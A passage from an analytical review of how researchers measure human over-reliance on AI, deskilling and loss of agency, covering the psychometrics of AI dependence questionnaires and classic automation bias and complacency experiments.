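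Sometimes the overlap is in the definition, so deleting an item won't remove it. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* describes dependence as voluntarily surrendering one's thinking to AI, which degrades one's own abilities. A survey can't test whether dependence causes a loss of ability if people must have lost ability to count as dependent.

Contamination does not determine every result. Alqahtani's questionnaire includes an item about reduced confidence without AI, so dependent students would be expected to score lower on academic self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with academic work. They scored higher, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25 after adjustment for daily use, year of study and other characteristics. Alqahtani cites a study of 1,142 Chinese undergraduates that found the opposite. The self-efficacy items are about general academic ability, so students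 who always have AI at hand may rate what they can do with it. Some students may also tend to agree with statements in general, which would raise their scores on both scales because a higher score meant more agreement on each.

The same survey offers some evidence that dependence scores measure more than hours of use. Students who used AI for one to two hours a day reported lower self-efficacy than those who used it for less than an hour, but students with higher dependence scores reported higher self-efficacy. If the scores reflected only hours of use, both measures should be related to self-efficacy in the same direction. However, this is one sample, and because Alqahtani entered both variables in one model, each coefficient shows only that variable's association with self-efficacy after adjusting for the other.

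### Surveys about lost skill

A questionnaire can be a contaminated measure of skill only if it asks about skill. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*, reported that such people are losing critical thinking skills, based on a survey that did not measure anyone's skills. For that survey, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically. They also rated whether AI had made six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating the quality of ideas, more or less effortful.

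Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The share of examples in which they reported less effort ranged from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension. Lee and colleagues list four possible reasons for reporting less effort, none of which amounts to losing a skill. People might think just as critically but find it easier with AI's support, hand the critical thinking to AI, do less of it, or confuse the effort of thinking critically with effort in general.

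The survey's clearest result is that participants who were more confident that AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. The odds roughly halved with each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.69). This could be complacency, but it could also be good sense, since tasks that AI does reliably need less checking, and 55 participants explained that they had skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial. Lee and colleagues write that the tools encourage over-reliance, but their data don't establish this because they did not record whether the AI's output was correct.

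Surveys of health workers have mostly recorded worry. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in the United States expressed concern when asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?" Ipsos polled 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients over four days in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Five trends expected to have an impact on healthcare* (2026). Of the patients, 68% were concerned, but they have no clinical skills to lose, so they must have had their doctors and nurses in mind. The question also combines two harms, over-reliance and loss of skill, because the report defines deskilling as over-reliance on AI that reduces skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

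*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported these figures as the shares of nurses and physicians who worry about losing their own skills. A larger survey suggests that this is a misreading, because physicians' concern varied with whose skills they were asked about. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that AI would lead to loss of their own skills, compared with 40% for their colleagues' skills and 70% for those of current medical students and residents. Since the colleagues are physicians too, respondents may be underestimating their own risk or overestimating everyone else's, although a physician could also be concerned about colleagues because of just one of them.

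Trainees, who cause the most concern, may fail to acquire skills rather than lose them. A hospital would then have to change their training, whereas a refresher course might be enough for an experienced doctor. Even the physicians who worried about their own skills were predicting a loss rather than reporting one. Those in the first ten years of their careers worried more than those with over 30 years in practice (35% versus 21%), but we can't tell from their answers whose skills had changed.

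### What people can report about themselves

Researchers who use questionnaires can reply that they have no other practical way to study habits across many tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that controlled studies tend to cover narrow fields with small samples. Their examples include a teacher revising an AI-generated picture about hand washing and a nurse checking an AI-written diabetes pamphlet against her hospital's guidelines, tasks few experimenters would think to set up. Finished work also doesn't show the thinking behind it, because someone who leaves the AI's text unedited may have checked every line. Dagnino and colleagues recommend collecting logs of real use, which would give more objective figures for prompts and time spent but would not record that checking either.

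This reply holds for things people can observe in themselves. A radiologist can say whether she looked at this morning's scans before turning on the AI system's markings, and why. Her own answer is also the most direct evidence available of whether she feels uneasy without the system, or whether she feels in control of her decisions.

The reply is not a valid measure of over-reliance in the strict sense, because she cannot report how many wrong markings she accepted. She would have rejected any she noticed. Nor is it a valid measure of deskilling if she has not read a scan unaided for six years, because she has had no chance to find out what she can still do. With a general statement such as "I rely too much on AI", she also has to decide what counts as too much. A better question would be in how many of the last ten cases where the system disagreed with her she changed her reading. She can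 count these, and the hospital can check her answer against its records.

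## Whether questionnaires separate distinct factors

Developers of AI dependence scales usually report that their items form several distinct factors. This is weaker evidence against one general harm than it may seem, because two factors can be statistically distinct and still so closely related that most people who score high on one also score high on the other. The scales also mostly separate factors such as using AI for company and using it for work, rather than over-reliance, deskilling and loss of agency.

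### How researchers compare factor models

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor. The resulting model implies certain correlations among the items, and software adjusts the loadings until these come as close as possible to the observed correlations. For a scale with four groups of items, on accepting AI answers, lost skill, unease without AI and lost control, a researcher might compare:

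- a one-factor model, in which all the items measure the same thing
- a correlated-factors model, in which each group has its own factor and the factors may correlate to any degree
- a second-order model, in which a general factor influences the four group factors and so produces all the correlations between them
- a bifactor model, in which every item loads directly on a general factor and also on a separate factor for its own group

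The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures how far a model misses the data. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of values that the model can adjust. If a model is right, χ² should be about as large as df, so any large excess indicates real misfit. Two common indices put that excess on a scale that readers can compare across studies:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

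CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents, and the zeros mark a baseline model in which no items correlate. A CFI of .92 means the model has 92% less misfit than the baseline. By convention, a CFI of at least .90 indicates acceptable fit and .95 good fit, while an RMSEA up to .08 indicates adequate fit and one below .06 close fit.

A correlated-factors model can meet both standards even if there is a strong general factor, because it places no limit on how closely the factors correlate. Two factors that correlate at .90 share 81% of their variance. But a sample of several hundred respondents is usually large enough to distinguish a correlation of .90 from 1, so the two-factor model fits better and researchers report two distinct constructs.

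Researchers often check whether scales measure distinct factors with the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the average correlation between items from the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that items correlate about as strongly across scales as within them. The usual ceilings of .85 and .90 are generous, since two scales with a ratio of .84 would pass even though they share about 70% of their variance.

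A second-order model can test for a general factor only if the scale has at least four group factors, because with three it fits exactly as well as the correlated-factors model. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, tested both models with 640 people in Turkey and reported good fit for both. The scale has three factors (cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal), so the second-order model's good fit adds no evidence for a general factor. The original developers had dropped a possible fourth factor, mood regulation, because it overlapped too much with negative consequences. If they had kept it, the second-order model could have fit worse than the correlated-factors model, and a good fit would have been some evidence for a general factor.

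Bifactor models avoid this problem, but they are so flexible that they often fit best even when a different structure produced the data.

### What the scales separate

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, gave the 22-item AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22) to two samples of 400 students at one university, using the first to find factors and the second to confirm them. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, measured dependency on large language models (LLMs) among 526 people in the UK and kept half of them for the confirmatory analysis. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a translation of that scale in Spain. Hossain and Nawmi developed the GenAI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS) with 382 undergraduates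 at a US university, who answered 20 items about using AI for academic writing. The table shows each team's preferred model.

| Scale | Respondents analysed | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | Correlations between factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDep-22 | 400 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence; loss of control | .994 | .018 | .21 to .26 |
| LLM-D12 | 263 | Instrumental and relationship dependency | .958 | .076 | about .71 |
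| LLM-D12, Spanish | 386 | Instrumental and relationship dependency | .91 | .10 | about .57 |
| GenAI-RTS | 375 | Deliberate use; critical evaluation; instrumental, dependent and dialogic reliance | .916 | .079 | −.07 to .89 |

All four teams also tried a one-factor model, and it fitted worse each time, although Wu and colleagues give no fit statistics for theirs. On the LLM-D12, χ² rose from 134 to 508 with only one more degree of freedom, which implies an RMSEA of about .18 for the one-factor model. The items on each scale therefore do not all measure a single thing. None of the four teams reports a bifactor model, so we can't tell from their fit statistics how much the items share.

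The estimation method also affects how poorly the one-factor model appears to fit. When Hossain and Nawmi treated the answers as points on a continuous scale, the model's CFI was .648. With a method for ordered categories, the CFI rose to .913, above the conventional minimum, but the RMSEA was still poor at .123.

In Spain the two-factor model fits badly by RMSEA, one of the two fit indices. Tran and colleagues argue that RMSEA tends to reject correct models with few degrees of freedom. But when they planned their sample size, they treated an RMSEA of .08 as a poor fit, and the 90% confidence interval for their result runs from .089 to .114. Two factors describe these answers better than one, but they don't fully account for how the items are related.

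The factors in the LLM-D12 also differ from the three harms. Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 items on four themes: personal relevance, emotional bonds, productivity and over-reliance for decisions. They ended with two factors. Relationship dependency covers seeking company from the LLM and sharing private matters with it, while instrumental dependency combines turning to it for decisions with feeling uneasy and less confident without it. The scale would give different profiles to someone who is lonely and someone who can't make a decision alone, but it cannot distinguish habitual reliance from lost confidence.

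Even these two factors barely meet a common criterion for distinctness: a factor should explain more of the variance in its own items than it shares with the other factor. Instrumental dependency explains 50.4% and shares 50.3%. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) of .589 suggests clearer separation, but it should be close to the correlation between the factors, which is .71.

Seven of the eight reverse-worded items failed an early check of whether agreement with an item rises with overall dependency. They included items on performing just as well and feeling just as certain without the LLM, which were the closest the scale came to asking about deskilling. Respondents may have misread them. If they didn't, their beliefs about what they could do unaided did not closely follow their dependency, which would be some evidence that the two are separate. Yankouskaya and colleagues removed the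 items, which improved the scale's statistics but meant they could not find out which explanation was right.

The best evidence for distinct factors is that two independent scales agree. Hossain and Nawmi expected planned use and checking AI output to form one factor, "strategic reliance", but found they were separate. They point to a 2025 scale from a university in Singapore, where students' reflective use and their caution about AI errors also formed separate factors. That team studied group problem-solving rather than writing. It found its factors in a sample of 800 students and checked them in two more samples, of 730 and 1,173. A student who plans carefully when to use AI may not check its output, and only checking protects against accepting errors.

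### Similar items, different results

If unease without AI and uncritical use of AI are separate, items about one should correlate weakly with items about the other on any scale. In a factor model, the correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For items on different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

On the GenAI-RTS, feeling uneasy about starting to write without AI and accepting AI output by default both load on dependent reliance, at .82 and .80, which implies a correlation of .66 between them. On the LLM-D12, feeling uneasy about making decisions without the LLM and using it as the usual source of help with decisions have an implied correlation of .59 in both the UK and Spain. But on the AIDep-22, feeling insecure without AI belongs to emotional dependence, and asking AI for answers before thinking belongs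 to cognitive dependence. Their implied correlation is about .14 (.77 × .78 × .23).

The wording differs, but hardly enough to explain a gap between .14 and .66. The number of items per topic doesn't explain it either, because a single item on unease can't form its own factor but could still have loaded weakly on dependent reliance. Students in China may experience emotional and cognitive dependence as less connected, or something about how Wu and colleagues built or administered the scale may have kept the groups of items apart. Their results are unusually tidy, since all 22 items loaded between .69 and .78 and none were dropped after the expert review. Both samples came from the same university, so the low correlations need replication elsewhere before anyone treats the two kinds of dependence as nearly independent.

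Hossain and Nawmi argue that reliance, which is a behaviour, should be measured separately from dependence, which involves emotional attachment. The argument is sound, but their scale doesn't fully follow it, because the dependent reliance factor includes an item about unease.

### How strong a general factor could be

The published correlations between factors allow a rough test for a general factor. Suppose that one general factor produces all the correlations among four scores, numbered 1 to 4. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings, so three products must be equal:

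r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

For the four factors of the AIDep-22, these products are .055, .060 and .055. A general factor would therefore fit very well, but its loadings would be only about .49, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance in each of the four. Good fit doesn't show that a general factor is strong, and the same is true of the factors in models with several.

Wu and colleagues say their model included an overall dependence factor above the other four, but the 203 degrees of freedom they report match a model in which the four factors correlate freely. A model with the overall factor would have 205, because it replaces six correlations with four loadings. The published fit statistics therefore do not seem to test the overall factor, even though the paper uses a total score.

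That total score is less unified than its high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha = .87) suggests. With item loadings of about .75 and such weakly related factors, the general factor would account for only about half of the variance in total scores. Most of the rest would come from the particular kinds of dependence. Alpha is high mainly because the questionnaire has 22 items and each correlates well with the others in its own group.

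On the GenAI-RTS, by contrast, the three products for deliberate use and instrumental, dependent and dialogic reliance are .34, .32 and .29, close to the equal values that one general factor would produce. Loadings of .89 for instrumental reliance, .86 for dialogic reliance, .66 for deliberate use and .62 for dependent reliance would reproduce all six correlations to within .03. Students who use AI to outline and rephrase also tend to discuss ideas with it, plan their use of it and accept its output uncritically.

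Critical evaluation does not fit this pattern. Its correlations with the first three kinds of use imply a loading of around .4 on the same general factor, and therefore a correlation of about +.24 with dependent reliance. The observed correlation is −.09. A single general factor cannot explain why students who check AI output more do not also depend on it more. For measuring over-reliance, this is the most useful separation in any of the four scales, because checking catches errors.

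Hossain and Nawmi's strategic reliance score combines two facets that relate differently to dependent reliance. Dependent reliance correlates at +.41 with deliberate use and −.09 with critical evaluation, and combining the two facets gives +.19. Hossain and Nawmi treat the combined figure as support for the scale because it is the lowest correlation between any two of their four types. But they also describe strategic and dependent reliance as conceptual opposites, which should correlate negatively. The positive sign could suggest a general tendency to rely on AI, but it comes from the deliberate use facet. That facet includes planning which sections to draft with AI, which only someone who intends to use AI would do.

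### One sample, two verdicts

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) reports an HTMT of .891 for instrumental and dialogic reliance, compared with .89 in the paper with Nawmi. The two papers almost certainly report the same finding. Both describe 382 undergraduates at a minority-serving university in the mid-Atlantic United States, 14 interviews and a pilot survey of 143 people. The subscale means and the number of students assigned to each type are identical, and both papers quote a student called Tyler on trying to disprove what the AI says.

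The papers disagree about whether the instrumental and dialogic factors are distinct. Hossain ran an exploratory analysis, which does not assign items to factors in advance. All eight instrumental and dialogic items loaded on the same factor, so he concludes that the data do not support treating the two as distinct. Hossain and Nawmi conclude that merging them is untenable, because the comparative fit index (CFI) is .135 lower in a three-factor model that combines them.

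That comparison exaggerates the case for separating instrumental from dialogic reliance, because the three-factor model also merges deliberate use with critical evaluation, which causes most of the misfit. The paper's four-factor model merges only deliberate use and critical evaluation. Its CFI is .795, compared with .781 for the three-factor model, so separating the two kinds of reliance improves CFI by just .014. The improvement is small but too large to be chance, since χ² falls by 66 for three degrees of freedom. A fairer test would merge only the two kinds of reliance in the five-factor model, but neither paper reports doing this.

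Instrumental and dialogic items correlate almost as strongly across the two scales as within them. On average, instrumental items correlate at .64 with each other and dialogic items at .61, and an HTMT of .89 implies that an instrumental item correlates at about .56 with a dialogic one. How much a student uses AI for instrumental tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, is therefore a good predictor of how much she uses it for dialogic ones, such as exploring ideas. The two are still different activities, and Hossain and Nawmi found that students who mainly did one or the other differed in how much they said AI helped their originality and critical thinking.

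### Amount of use and other shared influences

Hossain and Nawmi attribute the close relationship between instrumental and dialogic reliance to "engagement volume", meaning that both involve frequent contact with AI. That is plausible, but they did not control for it. Their correlations allow a rough check, because instrumental reliance covers routine uses such as outlining and summarising and can stand in for amount of use. The correlation between x and y with z held constant is:

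(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

| Correlation with dependent reliance | As reported | Holding instrumental reliance constant |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogic reliance | .55 | .26 |
| Deliberate use | .41 | .13 |
| Critical evaluation | −.09 | −.29 |
| Strategic reliance, combined | .19 | −.15 |

Among students who make similar routine use of AI, strategic and dependent reliance correlate negatively, as their definitions suggest. The positive correlation of .19 is therefore poor evidence for a general tendency to surrender judgement. However, this check is limited because students answered the instrumental items on the same seven-point scale as the rest. Holding those items constant also removes any general habit of agreeing with statements and part of any real tendency to rely on AI.

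The interviews fit the explanation based on use. All 14 students described several kinds of reliance that varied with the task, so a student who uses AI more has more occasions for each kind. Students who avoid AI could also raise the correlations, because they have little reason to agree with any statement about using it. Hossain found that 47 (13%) of the 361 students who answered an open question refused to use AI on principle. If two kinds of reliance were unrelated among users, and non-users made up 13% of the sample and scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on both, the correlation in the whole sample would be about .20. Alkan and colleagues' 640 respondents also included 48 non-users.

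The other scales give less support to this explanation. On the AIDep-22, the measure of use most closely related to dependence was the variety of things students used AI for, which correlated at .48 with the total score. Holding variety constant lowers the already weak correlations among the four factors by roughly a third, from .21–.26 to about .15–.19.

On the LLM-D12, more frequent users scored higher on both subscales. But frequency, together with device, location and method of interaction, explained only 15.9% of the variance in instrumental dependency and 19.0% in relationship dependency. Even if these predictors predicted high scores on both subscales for exactly the same people, they could contribute at most √(.159 × .190), or .17, to the correlation between the subscales. That correlation is about .62, as implied by the correlation of .71 between the factors. In Spain the limit is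 also .17, and the correlation between the subscales is about .49. A better measure of use might explain more, because respondents in the UK rated their frequency on a single item and most chose a number near the top of the scale.

Attitudes towards AI may matter more than use in explaining these scores. In the UK sample, trust in the LLM, acceptance of AI and internet addiction each predicted both kinds of dependency. These three, together with fear of AI and need for cognition, could contribute at most about .27 to the correlation between the subscales, leaving more than half of it unexplained. Similarly, when Hossain predicted the average of all 20 reliance items, students' beliefs about how useful and enjoyable AI is had a standardised coefficient of .63, compared with .31 for the breadth of their experience with it. A student who thinks well of AI could therefore score higher on every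 reliance subscale without having lost any ability to judge its output.

How much people use AI can also distort measures meant to capture something else. Students whose highest score was for dependent reliance rated their critical thinking at 4.18 out of 7, compared with 2.28 for those whose highest score was for strategic reliance. Hossain explains that the items asked whether students used AI to achieve each benefit, so students who held back from using it scored low whatever their ability. The dependent group had only 17 students, but this explanation does not depend on the group's size. If a researcher treated these items as a measure of cognitive ability in a factor analysis, heavy reliance would appear to go with better thinking.

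Three of the teams looked for common method variance with Harman's test, which checks whether a single factor accounts for most of the variance in the answers. Hossain found that the first factor accounted for 42.9% and, because this was below 50%, concluded that shared method was not a serious concern. Yankouskaya and colleagues and Tran and colleagues used a version of the test that fits a one-factor model. The model fit poorly in Yankouskaya and colleagues' data, and they reached a similar conclusion to Hossain's. The test can detect only an extreme problem. A questionnaire with 24% of its variance due to method, the average Podsakoff and colleagues reported, would pass easily, even though that is enough to make moderately related factors look closely related.

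### The missing joint analysis

None of these studies gave the same people separate scales for over-reliance, deskilling and loss of agency and then analysed the items together. So the finding that a dependence scale has two, four or five factors does not show whether the three harms are distinct.

The cognitive dependence factor of the AIDep-22 comes closest to testing whether reliance, lost skill and lost agency are distinct, because it includes an item on each. The items are asking AI for answers before thinking (reliance), becoming less able to solve problems independently (lost skill), and letting AI make one's decisions (lost agency). They load .78, .78 and .75 on the factor, which implies correlations of about .6 between them. So on the scale that separates kinds of dependence most sharply, people who report one of these harms tend to report the other two.

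This is some evidence that students experience the harms as one thing. But Wu and colleagues wrote the items to measure a single construct, and with only one item per harm, the questionnaire could not have shown three separate factors. The items also measure what students believe about themselves. Someone who often asks AI for answers might infer that her ability has declined, which would produce the same correlation even if it hadn't.

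A proper joint analysis would need several items for each harm, some worded so that agreement indicates less harm, and a separate record of how much each person uses AI. It would also need a fourth group of items, perhaps on distress when AI is unavailable, so that the data could contradict a second-order model. Even then, it could establish only how people's beliefs about the three harms are related.

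## Automation bias experiments

Psychologists studying aviation and process control (the supervision of plants such as power stations) were measuring over-reliance on automation long before chatbots, mostly without questionnaires. They gave people simulator tasks with an automated aid that was usually right, made it fail occasionally, and counted how often people went along with its mistakes.

The experiments studied automation bias and complacency. Automation bias means errors that people make because they rely on an automated cue instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Complacency means too little monitoring of an automated system that is usually right. Researchers still disagree about whether these are separate problems.

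### Errors of omission and commission

A radiologist makes an omission error when she misses a tumour because the detection software did not mark it. She makes a commission error when she orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow, although she could have seen from the scan that it was harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as commission errors, which leaves out omission errors.

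The standard experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. This half knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

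Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid therefore noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% instead of 59%, but that doesn't match the average in the table. It is the rate at which students followed wrong instructions.)

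The aid still raised the total score, because it was right about most events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design, but an experiment with students on a basic simulator can't show whether pilots would be better off without automation. It shows that people can do better overall with an aid while becoming much worse at catching its failures. A hospital that tracked only its radiologists' overall accuracy could miss this decline.

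The omission score is better controlled than the commission score. The control group faced the same events without an aid, so the difference in omissions must come from having one. Commission errors have no such baseline, because a person without an aid has no instruction to follow. Some of the 3.92 commission errors could be slips that students would have made anyway, though the control group's total implies that its members made almost none on the corresponding events. The omission score measures only attention, not judgement, because Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing the event.

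### Missed failures under multiple tasks

Skitka concludes that automation bias is not just a general tendency towards complacency. The control group rules out the possibility that the students were inattentive regardless of the equipment. But complacency researchers use the term for inattention caused by automation, and their main measure looks a lot like Skitka's omission score.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people track a target and manage fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, and participants were supposed to notice and step in. They detected about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught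 nearly all the failures, however reliable the system was.

So the same person could look complacent or vigilant depending on how many other tasks she had. This is a problem for using missed failures to measure a personal attribute. A radiologist might miss unmarked tumours on a busy night shift but catch them all in a quiet testing room, and both results would be accurate for the conditions in which they were measured.

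### One phenomenon or two

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same shift of attention away from the raw information. In this account, a reliable system, a heavy workload and a person's disposition all make that shift more likely. It usually has no consequences because the system is right, so the person learns that checking is unnecessary and checks less. If she notices a failure, she checks more for a while.

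Their account explains why workload matters so much. It also explains why some people look at the right gauge and still follow the aid, since they can look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. It implies that error counts understate the problem, because a person whose attention has drifted makes no error until the system does.

Other researchers think the differences between complacency and automation bias matter more. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a flawless diagnostic aid in a process-control simulation. The aid then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. That result fits two separate mechanisms, but a single mechanism could also explain it, since only wrong advice points people towards a particular mistake.

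An intervention that changed only one type of error would be better evidence, and Skitka's second experiment comes close to providing one. In the experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. One group was told only that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for the first, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. None of the training affected omission errors. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction affected either type of error.

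This is some evidence for two separate problems, but it isn't conclusive. Detecting an effect on one score but not the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. The students also averaged only 1.85 omission errors, and about half made none, so training had less room to reduce them.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling omission errors "over-reliance". They argue that people fail to notice what an alerting system has missed for many different reasons, and that the term leads organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which address only some of those reasons. Skitka's result supports this argument. A radiologist distracted by the system's false alarms, for example, may miss a tumour it left unmarked even if she didn't trust it.

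*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical article, divides automation bias differently, into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a person doesn't consult readily available evidence that the system is wrong. In the strong form, she knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and associates it with negligence. It treats the strong form as a surrender of judgement that interferes with a person's agency.

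If that is right, omission and commission errors can each take the weak or the strong form. A student who obeys a wrong instruction without checking the gauge shows the weak form, and one who reads the gauge and obeys anyway shows the strong form, but each counts as one commission error. Only the strong form is obviously connected with lost agency. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what people looked at before they decided.

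### How much monitoring is enough

A missed failure may not show complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, point out that a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. She is complacent only if she monitors the system less than she ought to, given how often it fails and what else needs her attention.

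In Skitka's gauge task, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds. Someone who checked it every 15 seconds, without fail, would miss a third of these events. Whether 15 seconds is too long depends on how rare the events are, how serious a miss is and how much each glance worsens performance on the joystick task. Without those figures, we can't tell from a miss rate of one third whether someone was complacent.

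Students with an aid that announced 94% of events had good reason to look at the gauges less. If they were dividing their attention sensibly, they should have done better at something else, most obviously the joystick task. Skitka found no significant difference in joystick tracking between students with and without the aid. Those with the aid also found the task just as difficult and said they tried just as hard. They seem to have become less vigilant without gaining much, although this evidence is indirect and doesn't show what the best possible monitoring would have been.

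Researchers can answer the objection more directly by recording which information people sample. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to call up each reading to see it, and the experimenters knew which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. They measured complacency as the gap between the readings a participant needed to check a diagnosis and the ones the participant opened. Participants generally opened too few, but those who had seen the aid fail during training opened more.

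This measure has a clear standard, complete verification, and it gives a score even when the aid is right, so researchers don't have to wait for it to fail. But complete verification may be more than is sensible. A system would save a radiologist no time if she had to re-read every scan in full before accepting its result.

Eye tracking serves a similar purpose when all the information is already on the screen. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found that when an aid missed a conflict, air traffic controllers' failure to spot it was associated with fewer looks at the radar display. But eye tracking can't show whether someone took in what she looked at. If a controller looks at two converging aircraft and doesn't react, her eye movements don't show whether she failed to register them or registered them and deferred to the aid.

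### Is there a complacent type of person?

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to identify people who might be complacent with any machine. Its items cover attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines, and its factors are confidence, reliance, trust and safety. The scale mostly measures attitudes towards machines rather than habits of monitoring them, and it has a mixed record of predicting who will miss an automation failure.

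In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) replaced an older complacency scale with ten new items. Answers from 475 people online formed two factors, one about using automation to ease workload and one about the need to monitor automation. The old scale correlated only with the workload factor, but only the monitoring factor predicted complacency (r = −.42; people who favoured monitoring were less complacent). The old scale therefore seems to have measured the part of the construct that does not predict complacency.

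The −.42 correlation, however, is between two sets of answers, because Merritt and colleagues asked people how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Some of the correlation probably reflects this shared method, and the study did not test whether people missed real malfunctions.

Before blaming the questionnaires, it is worth asking whether people's errors are consistent enough to predict. Skitka's second experiment allows a rough estimate. When each person has k chances to make an error, and the number of errors has a mean of M and a standard deviation of s, a standard formula (Kuder–Richardson 21) gives:

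reliability = k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M)/(k × s²)]

The omission score, based on six chances to make an error, has a mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 1.81, which gives a reliability of about .73. The commission score (mean 3.25, standard deviation 1.88) has a reliability of about .69. So some students, or pairs of students, were consistently more prone to these errors than others, at least within one session. A questionnaire with a reliability of .90 could correlate with these scores at up to about .8, so noise in the error counts would not explain a much lower correlation.

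Some questionnaire answers correlated well with errors in Skitka's first experiment. After the task, the 39 students with usable data rated how far the aid had let them off-load responsibility, and their ratings correlated .44 with omission errors and .66 with commission errors. Their belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated .44 with omission errors and .59 with commission errors. These correlations are far above the 0 to .20 that Dang and colleagues found between questionnaires and behavioural tests in other fields, probably because the questions were about the task the students had just finished rather than machines or life in general.

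Asking students about the aid afterwards has its own problem, because their errors may have shaped their answers. Students who thought the aid had given more bad instructions made fewer commission errors (−.44). Their suspicion may have protected them, or they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes because they checked the gauges. Skitka's summary reverses this relationship, stating that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

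Omission and commission errors had similar correlations with these attitudes, which suggests that the errors have a common source. But Skitka did not report the correlation between the two kinds of error, which would be the most direct evidence on whether the same people make both.

### Clinicians and wrong AI advice

Experiments with AI have mostly dropped the distinction between complacency and automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and treats the two terms as interchangeable for simplicity. The most common measure in these studies was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. Others measured how often people switched to the AI's answer, or how far they moved towards it. About 45% of the participants (9,000) came from one aircraft-identification study that measured switching.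 Switching to a correct answer is not an error, so the total number of participants overstates the evidence about automation bias.

Three of the studies found no automation bias. Their participants followed advice when it suited what they already believed. In one study, people deciding on teachers' contracts were more willing to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than similar teachers with Dutch ones. Romeo and Conti reply that selective use of advice can't explain why people follow wrong advice they are reluctant to accept. They cite an experiment in which radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. Both patterns probably occur, which makes the most common measure, agreement with wrong recommendations, hard to interpret. Someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have deferred to it, or may have been about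 to make the same mistake anyway.

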